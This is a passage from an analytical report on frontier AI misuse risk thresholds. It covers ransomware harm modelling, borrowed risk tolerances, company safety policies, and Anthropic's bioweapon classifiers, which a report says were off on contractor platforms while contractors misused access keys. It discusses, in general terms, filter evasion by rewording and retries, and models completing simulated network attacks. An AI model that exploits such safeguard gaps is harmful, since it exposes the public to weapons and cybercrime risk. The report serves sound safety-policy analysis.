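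Developers can respond to this uncertainty by building several models with different assumptions. If one model estimates the harm at $50 million and another at $500 million, but both show that the same safeguard would prevent the most harm, the developer can choose that safeguard with some confidence. However, models that rely on the same experts or data can agree because they share a mistake. Weather forecasters go further and average their models, giving more weight to those with better records. AI risk models have no such records yet, so any weights would be a matter of opinion.

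Risk models also go out of date. The workshop participants favoured recording the evidence for every assumption and revising a model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI or the discovery of a new kind of attack. For example, SaferAI's ransomware baseline assumes that 29% of groups break in through software flaws. If AI agents made such flaws so easy to exploit that this share doubled, the number of groups in the model would rise from nine or ten to about 19, and the estimated harm would double even if the success rate stayed the same.

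## Turning an assessment into a threshold

In the ransomware example, AI adds about $96 million of harm a year. Whether the developer should release the model also depends on the risk tolerance someone chooses, and that choice is a value judgement.

The same gap appears with much larger risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. For 18 of them, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% if business continues as usual. A catastrophe might mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Five risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, stayed above 10% even with practical countermeasures. Two people could accept all these estimates and still disagree about what to do. One might tolerate a 10% chance of losing $100 billion in return for faster medical research and the other might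 not, though hardly anyone would tolerate a 10% chance of a million deaths.

### Four ways to choose a tolerance

In comments to NIST on its first draft, Jonas Schuett and four colleagues at GovAI list four ways to choose a limit. A developer or regulator can adapt a limit from another industry, weigh harms against benefits, survey people, or infer a limit from risks that people already accept.

According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), most regulators seem to have borrowed their risk limits. Many use the same limit for the risk to any one person, a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the yearly chance that regulators accept ranges from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for tunnels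 and fixed installations in Switzerland. A developer that borrows a limit for such an accident still has to choose among figures that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

It also has to decide whether to limit the risk to each person or the risk of large accidents. The pandemic attack in the severity table has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing a million people. For each of the world's eight billion people, that is about a 1-in-80-million yearly chance of death, well within the one-in-a-million limit. But the Dutch nuclear regulator also limits large accidents, and its limit falls with the square of the number of deaths. It allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths and one in a billion for 1,000. If the rule were extended to a million deaths, far more than in an ordinary industrial accident, it would allow a yearly chance of one in a quadrillion. The pandemic attack's chance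 is 100 billion times higher.

Weighing harms against benefits is more work, and few regulators have done it systematically. The main exception Koessler and colleagues found is shipping. Maritime regulators used aviation to estimate how much benefit society requires for each death it risks, then applied that ratio to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue, which would be a poor measure for AI because a scientific discovery made with a model may earn its developer almost nothing.

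The developer must also measure benefits and harms from the same baseline. Suppose a model saves honest users $2 billion a year compared with having no AI, but only $50 million compared with the models they already use. A developer that weighs the $2 billion against only the harm its model adds beyond existing models will greatly exaggerate the case for release. Even when the benefits do exceed the harms, they may not go to the firms that lose their data.

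Surveys give the people who bear the risk a say, but their answers depend on how the question is worded. A yearly 1-in-100,000 chance of death sounds small, but in a country of 300 million it means 3,000 deaths a year, which sounds like a national emergency. It is also unclear whom to ask, since a model sold worldwide can harm people anywhere. Stelling and colleagues checked for this kind of public consultation when they rated companies' policies. For one company, they found no evidence that it had asked either the public or regulators what level of risk was acceptable.

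The last method is to base the threshold on risks people already tolerate. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes how the engineer Chauncey Starr applied this method to nuclear power. He proposed an upper limit equal to the risks people normally accept in everyday life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. The weakness is that people choose to drive because it gets them somewhere, but patients don't choose the risk of criminals attacking their hospital. People may also tolerate a risk only because they cannot avoid it.

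### What the aviation and nuclear limits cover

The best-known limit to borrow comes from aviation. Under American guidance from 1988, a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

The number began as a tolerance for accidents caused by all of an aircraft's systems combined. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that these systems caused about four accidents per 10 million flight hours. To improve on that record, the people who set the standard aimed for fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so they divided one in 10 million by 100.

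The Federal Aviation Administration has since replaced the 1988 guidance with *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". This means that nobody expects one during the whole working life of all the aircraft of a given type.

British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's annual risk of death from each plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reductions is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Engineers call this keeping the risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

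A developer could copy that structure. Suppose it refuses to add more than $100 million of ransomware harm a year, ignores anything below $1 million, and applies the British rule in between. Its estimate of $96 million is under the upper limit, but if capping criminals' usage would cost $2 million a year and prevent $49 million of harm, the developer would have to do it. With a single limit of $100 million, it would not have had to prevent that harm. Critics consider the British rule vague because nobody has defined "grossly disproportionate" precisely, but the rule keeps a developer from stopping as soon as its estimate falls below the upper limit.

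The numbers themselves transfer badly to misuse because American regulators in both industries leave deliberate acts out of their limits. The FAA tells engineers to consider lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage, and a later paper from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, confirms that its reactor safety goals do not address sabotage either.

Accidents are easier to put numbers on than misuse, partly because machines do not try to defeat their safety systems. If two independent backups each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But someone who finds wording that gets past one chatbot filter will try it on a second, so multiplying the two filters' failure rates would make the pair look far safer than it is.

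Retries cause a similar problem. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a scale that safety engineers use to grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed. The highest of its four grades allows a failure rate of at most 0.01%, and the lowest allows up to 10%. A chatbot that refuses nine out of ten malicious requests would only just reach the lowest grade, and a malicious user who is refused can ask again.

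AI also has no obvious equivalent to the flight hour as a unit for measuring risk. If a developer accepted one catastrophe per billion conversations, and users had a billion conversations a day with its chatbot, the developer would be accepting an average of one catastrophe a day.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

A limit needs a definite scope before anyone can calculate with it. Koessler and colleagues discuss which harms should count, over what period, in which places, and how directly the model must have caused them. A limit on harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. They also recommend stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

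For the ransomware profile, suppose the developer will allow at most $100 million of added harm a year worldwide, compared with having no AI. Adding the $50 million baseline gives $150 million, which is 600 successful attacks at $250,000 each. With AI, criminals make 19,500 attempts a year, so their success rate can be at most 600 ÷ 19,500, or about 3.1%. The developer estimated a rate of 3%, which puts the model just within the limit.

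Suppose the number of attempts doubled. The success rate would have to stay below about 1.5%, but criminals in the example already succeed 2% of the time without AI. A model that led to 39,000 attempts would therefore break the limit even if it made no attack more likely to work. A test of the model's hacking skill would not reveal this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* makes the general point that capability-based criteria suit such risks poorly, because a model's performance alone does not reveal them. The developer would have to limit the number of attempts, for instance by banning accounts.

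If attempts stay near 19,500, the developer can convert the 3.1% success rate into a test score by asking experts what success rate they would expect if criminals had a model with a given score, much as SaferAI did with its benchmark tasks. The capability threshold is the score at which they expect 3.1%. A better model would probably also attract more criminals, so it is safer to ask the experts to estimate the number of attempts at each score too. The expert answers in this example are invented.

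| Test score | Attempts a year | Success rate | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12,000 | 2.2% | $16 million |
| 40% | 15,500 | 2.6% | $51 million |
| 60% | 19,500 | 3.0% | $96 million |
| 80% | 25,000 | 3.6% | $175 million |

Added harm reaches $100 million at a score of about 61%, so the developer sets its capability threshold there. It can then test each new model without estimating the number of ransomware groups again. The table also shows how good the safeguards must be. A model that scores 80% would lead to 900 successful attacks. The limit allows 600, so the safeguards would have to prevent a third of the 900.

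A threshold is hard to defend without a table like this. The company that had consulted nobody about its tolerance used a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, as one of its warning signs. Stelling and colleagues wrote that the choice seemed arbitrary because the company had not explained how that score related to risk.

The capability threshold should move when conditions change, even if the tolerance stays the same. Suppose firms improve their backups and a successful attack costs them only $125,000. The baseline falls to $25 million, the limit allows 1,000 successful attacks, and the permitted success rate rises to 5.1%, so a more capable model would be acceptable. If criminals found a way to do twice as much damage, the threshold would have to fall.

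Koessler and colleagues think companies mostly leave likelihood out of this calculation when they choose capability thresholds. Companies seem to ask whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe, rather than how likely the catastrophe is. This can make a threshold too strict, because few people may want to carry out the attack or society may be well defended against it.

### Safety margins

The estimate of $96 million is 4% below the limit, and nobody can estimate ransomware damage to within 4%. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the true harm is between $24 million and $384 million. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution with a median of $96 million, there is a 48% chance that the true harm is over the limit. The mean is about $137 million because the highest values pull it up.

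Raman and colleagues describe two ways to compare an uncertain estimate with a threshold. The developer can check whether the average is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the range is. This model fails both checks, although it would pass if the developer used the middle estimate.

Each rule implies a different capability threshold. If the range always extends from a quarter of the middle estimate to four times it, the average stays within the limit only when the middle estimate is $70 million or less. With 19,500 attempts, the success rate must then stay below about 2.5% instead of 3.1%. If the upper end must stay within the limit, the middle estimate can be at most $25 million and the success rate at most 1.5%, which is again a lower rate than criminals achieve without AI.

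When the range overlaps the threshold, Raman and colleagues recommend collecting more data before deciding. The developer has a good reason to measure carefully. If better trials narrowed the range to a factor of two either way, the upper-end rule would accept a middle estimate of up to $50 million, twice as much as before.

The right margin also depends on what happens if the estimate is wrong. Koessler and colleagues favour a wider margin for severe and irreversible harms. A developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so for downloadable models, Raman and colleagues suggest a threshold well short of human expertise, for example halfway to it. They also suggest setting some thresholds as if the model had no safeguards, because they regard almost all current safeguards as unreliable.

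When a developer sets too large a margin, honest users lose a useful model. Analysts can also easily apply a margin several times without noticing. An analyst who picks a cautiously high value for each of the four ransomware inputs gets a total almost six times the upper end of the simulated range. It is better to estimate every input as accurately as possible and then apply one margin at the end, where reviewers can see it and debate its size.

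### When separate limits add up

If each profile has a limit of $100 million a year, nine profiles can together add $900 million a year. Writing a profile for each of the 560 combinations of attacker, target and method that SaferAI considered would raise that total to $56 billion. Small chances of catastrophe add up in a similar way. Fifty independent profiles, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, give about a 5% chance of at least one catastrophe in a year and 39% in a decade.

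Aviation's limit on each failure is so strict because regulators had to allow for a hundred possible failures. The FAA once took the same approach to rocket launches, with a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016, it replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total hardly changed, but operators gained some freedom in how to divide it among the three dangers. A rocket with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and none from the other two would have failed under the old rule but passes under the new one.

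A developer faces the same choice. Suppose it will accept $100 million of total added harm from nine profiles. Ransomware against small firms adds $96 million and each of the others adds $10 million, for a total of $176 million. If the developer divides the allowance equally, each profile gets about $11 million. Ransomware far exceeds its limit, while the other eight profiles pass and the developer has no reason to reduce their harm. With a single limit on the total, the developer has to remove $76 million of harm but can do so wherever it is cheapest.

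The drawback of a total is that the developer has to estimate everything that belongs in it, including attacks nobody has thought of. It could reserve part of the allowance for those. Murray and colleagues suggest treating each modelled scenario as a sample of a wider category and converting the general threshold into one for that scenario. For example, if ransomware against small firms makes up a tenth of the harm AI adds to cybercrime, a limit of $1 billion for cybercrime becomes $100 million for the scenario. The weak point is the estimate of that share. If the true share is a twentieth, the developer could meet the $100 million limit while AI adds $2 billion in harm from cybercrime.

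The risks allowed for separate models also add up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, gave an example of a quantitative limit in its *Request for Comments on the AISI Draft Document* (2024), which responds to the first NIST draft. Under that limit, the developer promises not to deploy a model with more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing over 1,000 deaths. If companies released 20 models a year, each exactly at that limit, the chance of at least one such disaster would be 2% a year and 18% over ten years, even though every company had kept its promise. A limit on the total risk has to come from a government or an agreement among the companies.

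MIRI's example is also surprisingly lenient for an organisation so worried about AI. If a deployment lasts about a year, a chance of 1 in 1,000 is ten times the annual chance that British regulators consider unacceptable for 1,000 deaths from transporting dangerous substances.

### Whether risk estimates should decide releases

The simplest way to use a risk threshold is to compare it with the estimate and release the model if the estimate is lower. The argument for doing so has three premises:

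1. A developer should release a model only if the harm it adds is within a tolerance chosen beforehand.
2. A risk estimate is an estimate of that harm, whereas a capability test measures only one of its causes.
3. Current estimates are accurate enough to show which side of the limit a model is on.

Koessler and colleagues accept the first two. They add that risk thresholds can measure the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, so a developer can see whether it is spending heavily on the smaller one. Capability thresholds set separately for each field may allow far more risk in one than in another.

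Koessler and colleagues reject the third premise. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst harms are rare. The information is also divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about the people who might misuse them. They therefore recommend using risk estimates mainly to set capability thresholds, and then relying on those thresholds for most decisions. GovAI's comments to NIST make the same recommendation, but this isn't independent support, because Schuett and Anderljung helped write both documents.

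One objection is that the capability threshold is only as reliable as the estimate behind it. The 61% score in the ransomware example depends on a guess about the number of attempts. If that guess is half the true number, the threshold is wrong too, and the test's precision makes the error harder to notice.

The best reply is that the developer can set a capability threshold long before the model is ready, when it is under less pressure and outsiders have time to criticise the estimate. If it makes the estimate just before a release, it has a strong motive to keep the number low, and the uncertainty gives it room to do so. Reducing the number of groups, the attempts per group and the success rate by 15% each would cut the added harm from $96 million to about $40 million, and nobody could prove that any of the three new figures was wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to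 a different assessor, which would make it harder to aim for a convenient total. Test scores are harder to adjust in this way.

Murray and colleagues also defend numbers for other reasons. People who state numbers can see where they disagree, and later evidence can prove the numbers wrong. A developer that avoids numbers still has to judge whether the risk is low enough, but nobody can inspect that judgement. To check whether reviewers would notice bad figures, the team asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 probabilities, three of which had been falsified along with their supporting reasons. The expert objected to all three. A falsified rating of "moderate" would have been harder to catch. The test is weak evidence about biological weapons, however, because it involved one expert and three false figures in a field with many recorded attacks.

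The claim that numbers can be proved wrong holds better for the parts of an estimate than for its total. A trial can show that a predicted success rate is wrong, but added damage of $96 million would be too small to detect. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now, so they are closer to Koessler and colleagues than the argument suggests. Both groups want developers to make the estimates but not to base a release on them alone.

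Even in aviation, which has far better data, the FAA wants numbers to supplement engineering judgement rather than replace it. It requires designers to assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however unlikely, and to make sure that the failure would not be catastrophic. For some emergency evacuation equipment, where it cannot work out the probabilities, it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

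An AI developer could reasonably treat its estimates in the same one-sided way. If an estimate was above the limit, the developer would stop the release, or at least send the decision to the board or a regulator, as Koessler and colleagues suggest. If the estimate was below the limit, the model would still have to pass its capability tests or have the required safeguards before release. The developer would then gain much less by understating its estimates.

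MIRI thinks that capability measurement, like threat modelling, may be too uncertain to guide action, and that this may not change soon. A test that is too easy, or that fails to bring out a model's full abilities, can make a dangerous model look harmless. RAND's cyber trial supports this worry, since coding agents solved every challenge only a few months after people with chatbots had mostly failed the hard ones. MIRI concludes that it may be inappropriate to widely release a powerful model whose abilities are unclear.

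Following that advice strictly could block nearly every powerful new model, because some uncertainty always remains, and people would miss out on the benefits of those models. A developer can often respond to uncertainty with a smaller or reversible release instead of none. MIRI allows for this when it recommends giving people access through the developer's servers before letting anyone download a model.

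MIRI wants numerical limits, even though it concedes there is no good way yet to tell whether a model has crossed one. For the most severe risks, it would therefore also require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and have independent experts assess it. A safety case still requires estimates, because developers must argue that the risk is low. But when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, a numerical limit alone would let the developer go ahead, while MIRI's proposal would require evidence of safety first.

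### Who should set the tolerance

Khlaaf and Myers West object to the underlying assumption that the developer may choose how much risk to tolerate. They follow Starr, who held that in a democracy technologists should only estimate the risks, and elected representatives and regulators, who answer to the public, should decide how much risk to accept. In their view, AI companies now make that decision by default because governments have not agreed on limits, and the companies have an interest in the outcome. Their paper is mainly about the military use of unreliable AI systems, but the argument applies at least as strongly to misuse, where the victims may never have used the model or had any say in its release.

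Few others in this debate would defend leaving the choice to companies. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds, and MIRI wants qualified third parties to set or at least approve them. But companies keep releasing models in the meantime. A company that declines to choose a tolerance still accepts some risk with each release, and nobody outside can tell how much. Publishing a provisional figure, with the reasons for it, would at least let legislators see the figure and reject it.

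A provisional figure risks becoming permanent. Khlaaf and Myers West think people already accept arbitrary limits because no official ones exist, and MIRI fears that weak arguments for meeting a threshold could become standard practice. An expiry date would help, as would a commitment to adopt any stricter limit a regulator sets.

Governments could start from the severity figures that California and New York have already written into law. A legislature would still have to set a maximum acceptable yearly probability of harm that severe, and specify whether it applies to each model, each company or the whole industry.

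## The thresholds developers and governments have set

No legislature has set a maximum yearly probability of catastrophic misuse, so most of the limits now in use are ones companies set for themselves. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies of the kind promised at Seoul. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR, which found that nine of the twelve policies included capability thresholds and nine included conditions for halting a deployment. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic word their thresholds very differently. None gives a yearly probability of harm, so a reader has to work back from the wording to a threat profile to find out how much risk a company accepts.

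### Capabilities, expected harm and scenarios

OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines its thresholds by what a model can do. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if it can automate entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws useful to attackers. It is "Critical" if it can build working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

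Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework instead defines its cyber threshold by a result. A model reaches the threshold if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues still used both of these versions when they compared the companies in July 2026.

Meta starts from threat scenarios. Under the framework it revised in April 2026, it simulates the path to a catastrophic outcome and asks whether the model would contribute substantially to that outcome.

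| Threshold | What crosses it | Actor | Harm implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber "High" | Automating whole attacks, or the discovery and use of flaws | Not named | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Enough uplift to add expected harm | Not named | "Severe", with no figure |
| Meta | Substantially contributing to a scenario | Depends on the scenario | Catastrophic, with no probability |
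| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helping people make and use them | People with basic technical training | "Catastrophic", with no figure |

The harm in OpenAI's row comes from its framework's general definition of severe harm. The dollar figure in that definition is at least a hundred times the $1 billion in California's law, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under that law even if the harm it could cause fell far short of what OpenAI calls severe.

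The same model can cross one company's threshold and not another's. Suppose the model in the ransomware example, which adds $96 million of harm a year, can break into a reasonably defended firm from start to finish. It is High under OpenAI's wording, even if few criminals would use it. Under Google DeepMind's wording, the company would also have to estimate how many criminals there are and how much each attack costs, and $96 million might not count as severe. A model that doubled the number of attacks without making any of them more skilful could cross Google DeepMind's threshold without crossing OpenAI's.

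Google DeepMind's phrase can also be read in two ways. It could mean that the added expected harm must itself be severe, or only that the harm must come from an event of severe scale. Suppose a model doubles the yearly chance of the pandemic attack in the severity table, which would kill a million people, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. That adds 100 expected deaths a year, which may not be enough under the first reading. Under the second, almost any increase in the chance of such an attack would qualify.

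OpenAI's wording is the easiest for an outsider to check, because a tester can see whether a model completes an attack on a simulated network. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the simulated 32-step corporate attack in two of ten runs. It classified the model as High, added safeguards and started an access programme for trusted users. However, a tester cannot settle whether the simulated network was "reasonably hardened", because OpenAI decides that.

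Companies often act before they know whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its High level for biology, which concerns how much a model helps novices compared with the tools of 2021, but treated the model as if it did. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). How confident a company must be before it rules out a capability therefore matters as much as the threshold's wording, and is much harder for outsiders to see.

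### What Anthropic now promises

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July, according to Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's February rewrite of its policy separated what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The earlier policy had committed Anthropic to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels regardless of what competitors did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic therefore says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post explaining the rewrite, the company says it had hoped to work with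 governments on safeguards that one company can hardly achieve alone.

For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's own plan differs greatly from what it recommends for all developers. It recommends that any developer whose model crosses the threshold argue convincingly that neither use of its products nor theft of the model would make a catastrophe from such weapons much more likely. This would probably require security roughly at RAND's SL4, the level meant to withstand OC4 operations. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying pathways and share recommendations with policymakers. A model crossing the threshold does not necessarily mean that Anthropic would stop releasing it.

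The rewrite also removed cyberattacks, which an earlier version had listed as a possible danger, though it described the threshold and the required safeguards as "not clear at present". As Anterola and colleagues point out, Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated corporate attack in six of ten runs, three times as often as GPT-5.5, without triggering anything in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic still kept the model from general release, but nobody outside the company could have predicted that from its policy. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but still finds it odd to leave them out.

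### Known weapons and the filters that were off

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models up to 15 July and sets out two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, an AI model would significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it.

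Anthropic has treated its leading models as past this threshold since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The estimated risk therefore depends mainly on the safeguards, especially the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company examined these classifiers and found they had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Many of the vendors who vetted the contractors had no screening that could have stopped even the unskilled actors in the threat model.

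Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message sent in the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that nobody used the gap to get help with a weapon, although the search relied on one model to recognise requests that a careful person would disguise.

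The risk estimate is less reassuring. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low" without considering the contractor platforms. It had no threat profile for them, and more careful estimates of the other routes would not have revealed the omission. Anthropic has corrected the February rating to "low" and now thinks it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". It learned of one such issue in April from an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was available to them for about two weeks without the biological classifiers.

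### A new threshold for novel weapons

The second threat model covers more capable actors and new weapons that could cause a disaster on the scale of a pandemic. Anthropic cites the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies judge that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes. The company rewrote its threshold for this threat model between April and July 2026.

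| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates |
| Model's contribution | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise |
| Harm | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Under the new wording, the model must let the team do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The threshold now requires less harm, which makes it stricter, but a much greater contribution from the model, which makes it looser.

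The change in the required contribution determined whether Anthropic's models crossed the threshold, since they would have crossed the old one if it were read literally. In April, Anthropic had acknowledged that the old wording, taken at face value, already applied to "many models", but it considered this reading overly literal and thought it did not reflect the risk it cared about. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes in its August report that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant actors, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold.

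The new wording describes a threat profile better because it specifies a particular obstacle and what would count as a model removing it, whereas "significant help" could include a competent summary of published research. But thezvi worries that it covers only one path to the harm. Suppose ten teams already have a specialist, and each has a 1% chance of success per year. A model that doubled those chances but could not replace a specialist would raise the expected number of successes from one per decade to two without crossing the threshold. thezvi also thinks companies should need much stronger reasons to loosen a rule when a model is about to break it, because a rule they can easily loosen at that point does not constrain them.

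The published evidence is stronger for parts of the work than for the whole. On one test of biological sequence design, Mythos Preview scored above the 75th percentile of human participants. Anthropic called this a necessary but not sufficient early sign of the relevant ability. Results from whole-protocol trials were less consistent. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and the ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Because the groups were small and Anthropic published no intervals for these ratios, a result of 1.97 is very weak evidence that the true ratio was below 2.

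None of these trials measures substitution directly. That would require comparing a team that has the model with a similar team that has a world-leading specialist, and there are only a few hundred such specialists to recruit. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, notes that Anthropic's finding depended heavily on evaluations by people. The newest automated test for this threshold that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026.

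Anthropic concluded in August that both weapons risks were low, with substantial uncertainty about novel weapons, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company does not define "low" as a probability. Someone could reasonably use the word for a yearly chance of either 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. For an attack as deadly as COVID-19, which killed about seven million people by the official count, the first would mean 70,000 expected deaths a year and the second 70. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can demand an outside review of these reports but did not ask for one in August.

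Stating a threshold as a number would help, but outsiders would still need to see the evidence. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which is not a misuse threshold, partly depends on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR read the unredacted August report and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had met the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers leaned toward thinking it had not. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It had redacted forecasts about those models from METR's published assessment, so the public can't check the reasoning.

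Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). That reason is broader than either weapons threshold.

### Converting the wording into dollars

Anterola and colleagues wanted a common unit in which outsiders could compare these policies. They chose expected harm per year. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts (N), the chance of success (P) and the harm per success (h), once with AI and once without. They subtract the second product from the first, add up the differences, and multiply by a factor s for how openly the developer releases the model:

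Added harm = s × Σ (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀)

In the invoice-fraud example, the sum is $12 million minus $4 million, or $8 million. A public release has s = 1, so it adds $8 million of harm a year. If restricting the model to trusted customers removed 90% of the exposure, s would be 0.1 and the added harm would be $800,000 a year.

For cybercrime, they start from Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate of $500 billion in damage a year and divide it among ten types of attack. They estimate that a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion in damage a year. About $49.7 billion would come from common crimes by less skilled attackers, such as phishing and business email fraud. The rest, about $18.3 billion, would come from more skilled groups and states.

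They compare the total with $1 billion, a figure from California's law. To stay below it, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what a public release would create. They conclude that public release of the most advanced models exceeds the limit, internal use clearly does not, and release to trusted customers could be acceptable if auditors confirmed that the controls work.

The inputs are weak, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the release factors and the effects of AI themselves, and adjusted the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion. They treat that total as damage without AI, although Lukosiute and colleagues estimated damage in a world where some criminals already used AI. They also assume that AI does not help defenders. The table shows how the estimate for public release changes with two of these choices. Its three rows use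 the central figure and both ends of Lukosiute and colleagues' interval.

| Baseline damage a year | No help for defenders | AI defences stop half the added common crime | AI defences stop all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | $8.6 billion | $3.7 billion |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | $43.1 billion | $18.3 billion |
| $1 trillion | $136 billion | $86 billion | $37 billion |

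Every figure in the table is above $1 billion, which supports the conclusion about public release. That conclusion also depends on how much AI helps attackers, which the table holds fixed. The result falls to about $0.9 billion if the baseline is $100 billion, defences stop all the added common crime, and Anterola and colleagues have overestimated AI's effect on the remaining attacks by a factor of four. Each of these assumptions is fairly pessimistic about the original estimate, but not absurd.

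The $1 billion limit is also very easy to exceed, since it is 0.2% of the central baseline. Anterola and colleagues use it only as a rough reference, because California's figure applies to a single incident, while their estimate is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. The comparison therefore shows that a capable public model could plausibly do a lot of damage in total, but not that it would cause the kind of event the law describes.

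The verdict on trusted customers is much more sensitive to how much of the exposure restrictions let through. The central estimate is $0.7 billion a year if they let through 1% and $1.4 billion if they let through 2%. To tell these two cases apart, auditors would need to know how often impostors pass identity checks, how often users get around the filters and how often customers lose their passwords. They would also need to know about failures like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, which the company missed for eleven months.

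### A minimum threshold for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that doesn't depend on these dollar figures. Under their proposal, every developer would add safeguards once a model can sometimes complete the whole 32-step attack using at most 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The threshold needs a token limit because models succeed more often when they can work for longer. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack, but both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold in April.

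An outsider could check this threshold, which is a considerable advantage. Anterola and colleagues also try to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, one success is always enough. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a range from about 0.25% to 45%. A model that completes 1% of attacks would have about a 10% chance of crossing the threshold in ten runs, and one that completes 10% would have a 35% chance of not crossing it. If the lower end had to exceed 5%, a model would need three successes in ten runs, and GPT-5.5 would not have crossed the threshold.

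The proposed threshold also can't distinguish between models that have already passed it. Anterola and colleagues suggest higher thresholds for those models, based on their ability to find unknown flaws without help and their ability to break into hardened targets. They keep the two abilities separate because models improve at them at different speeds.

### Why there is no figure for biology

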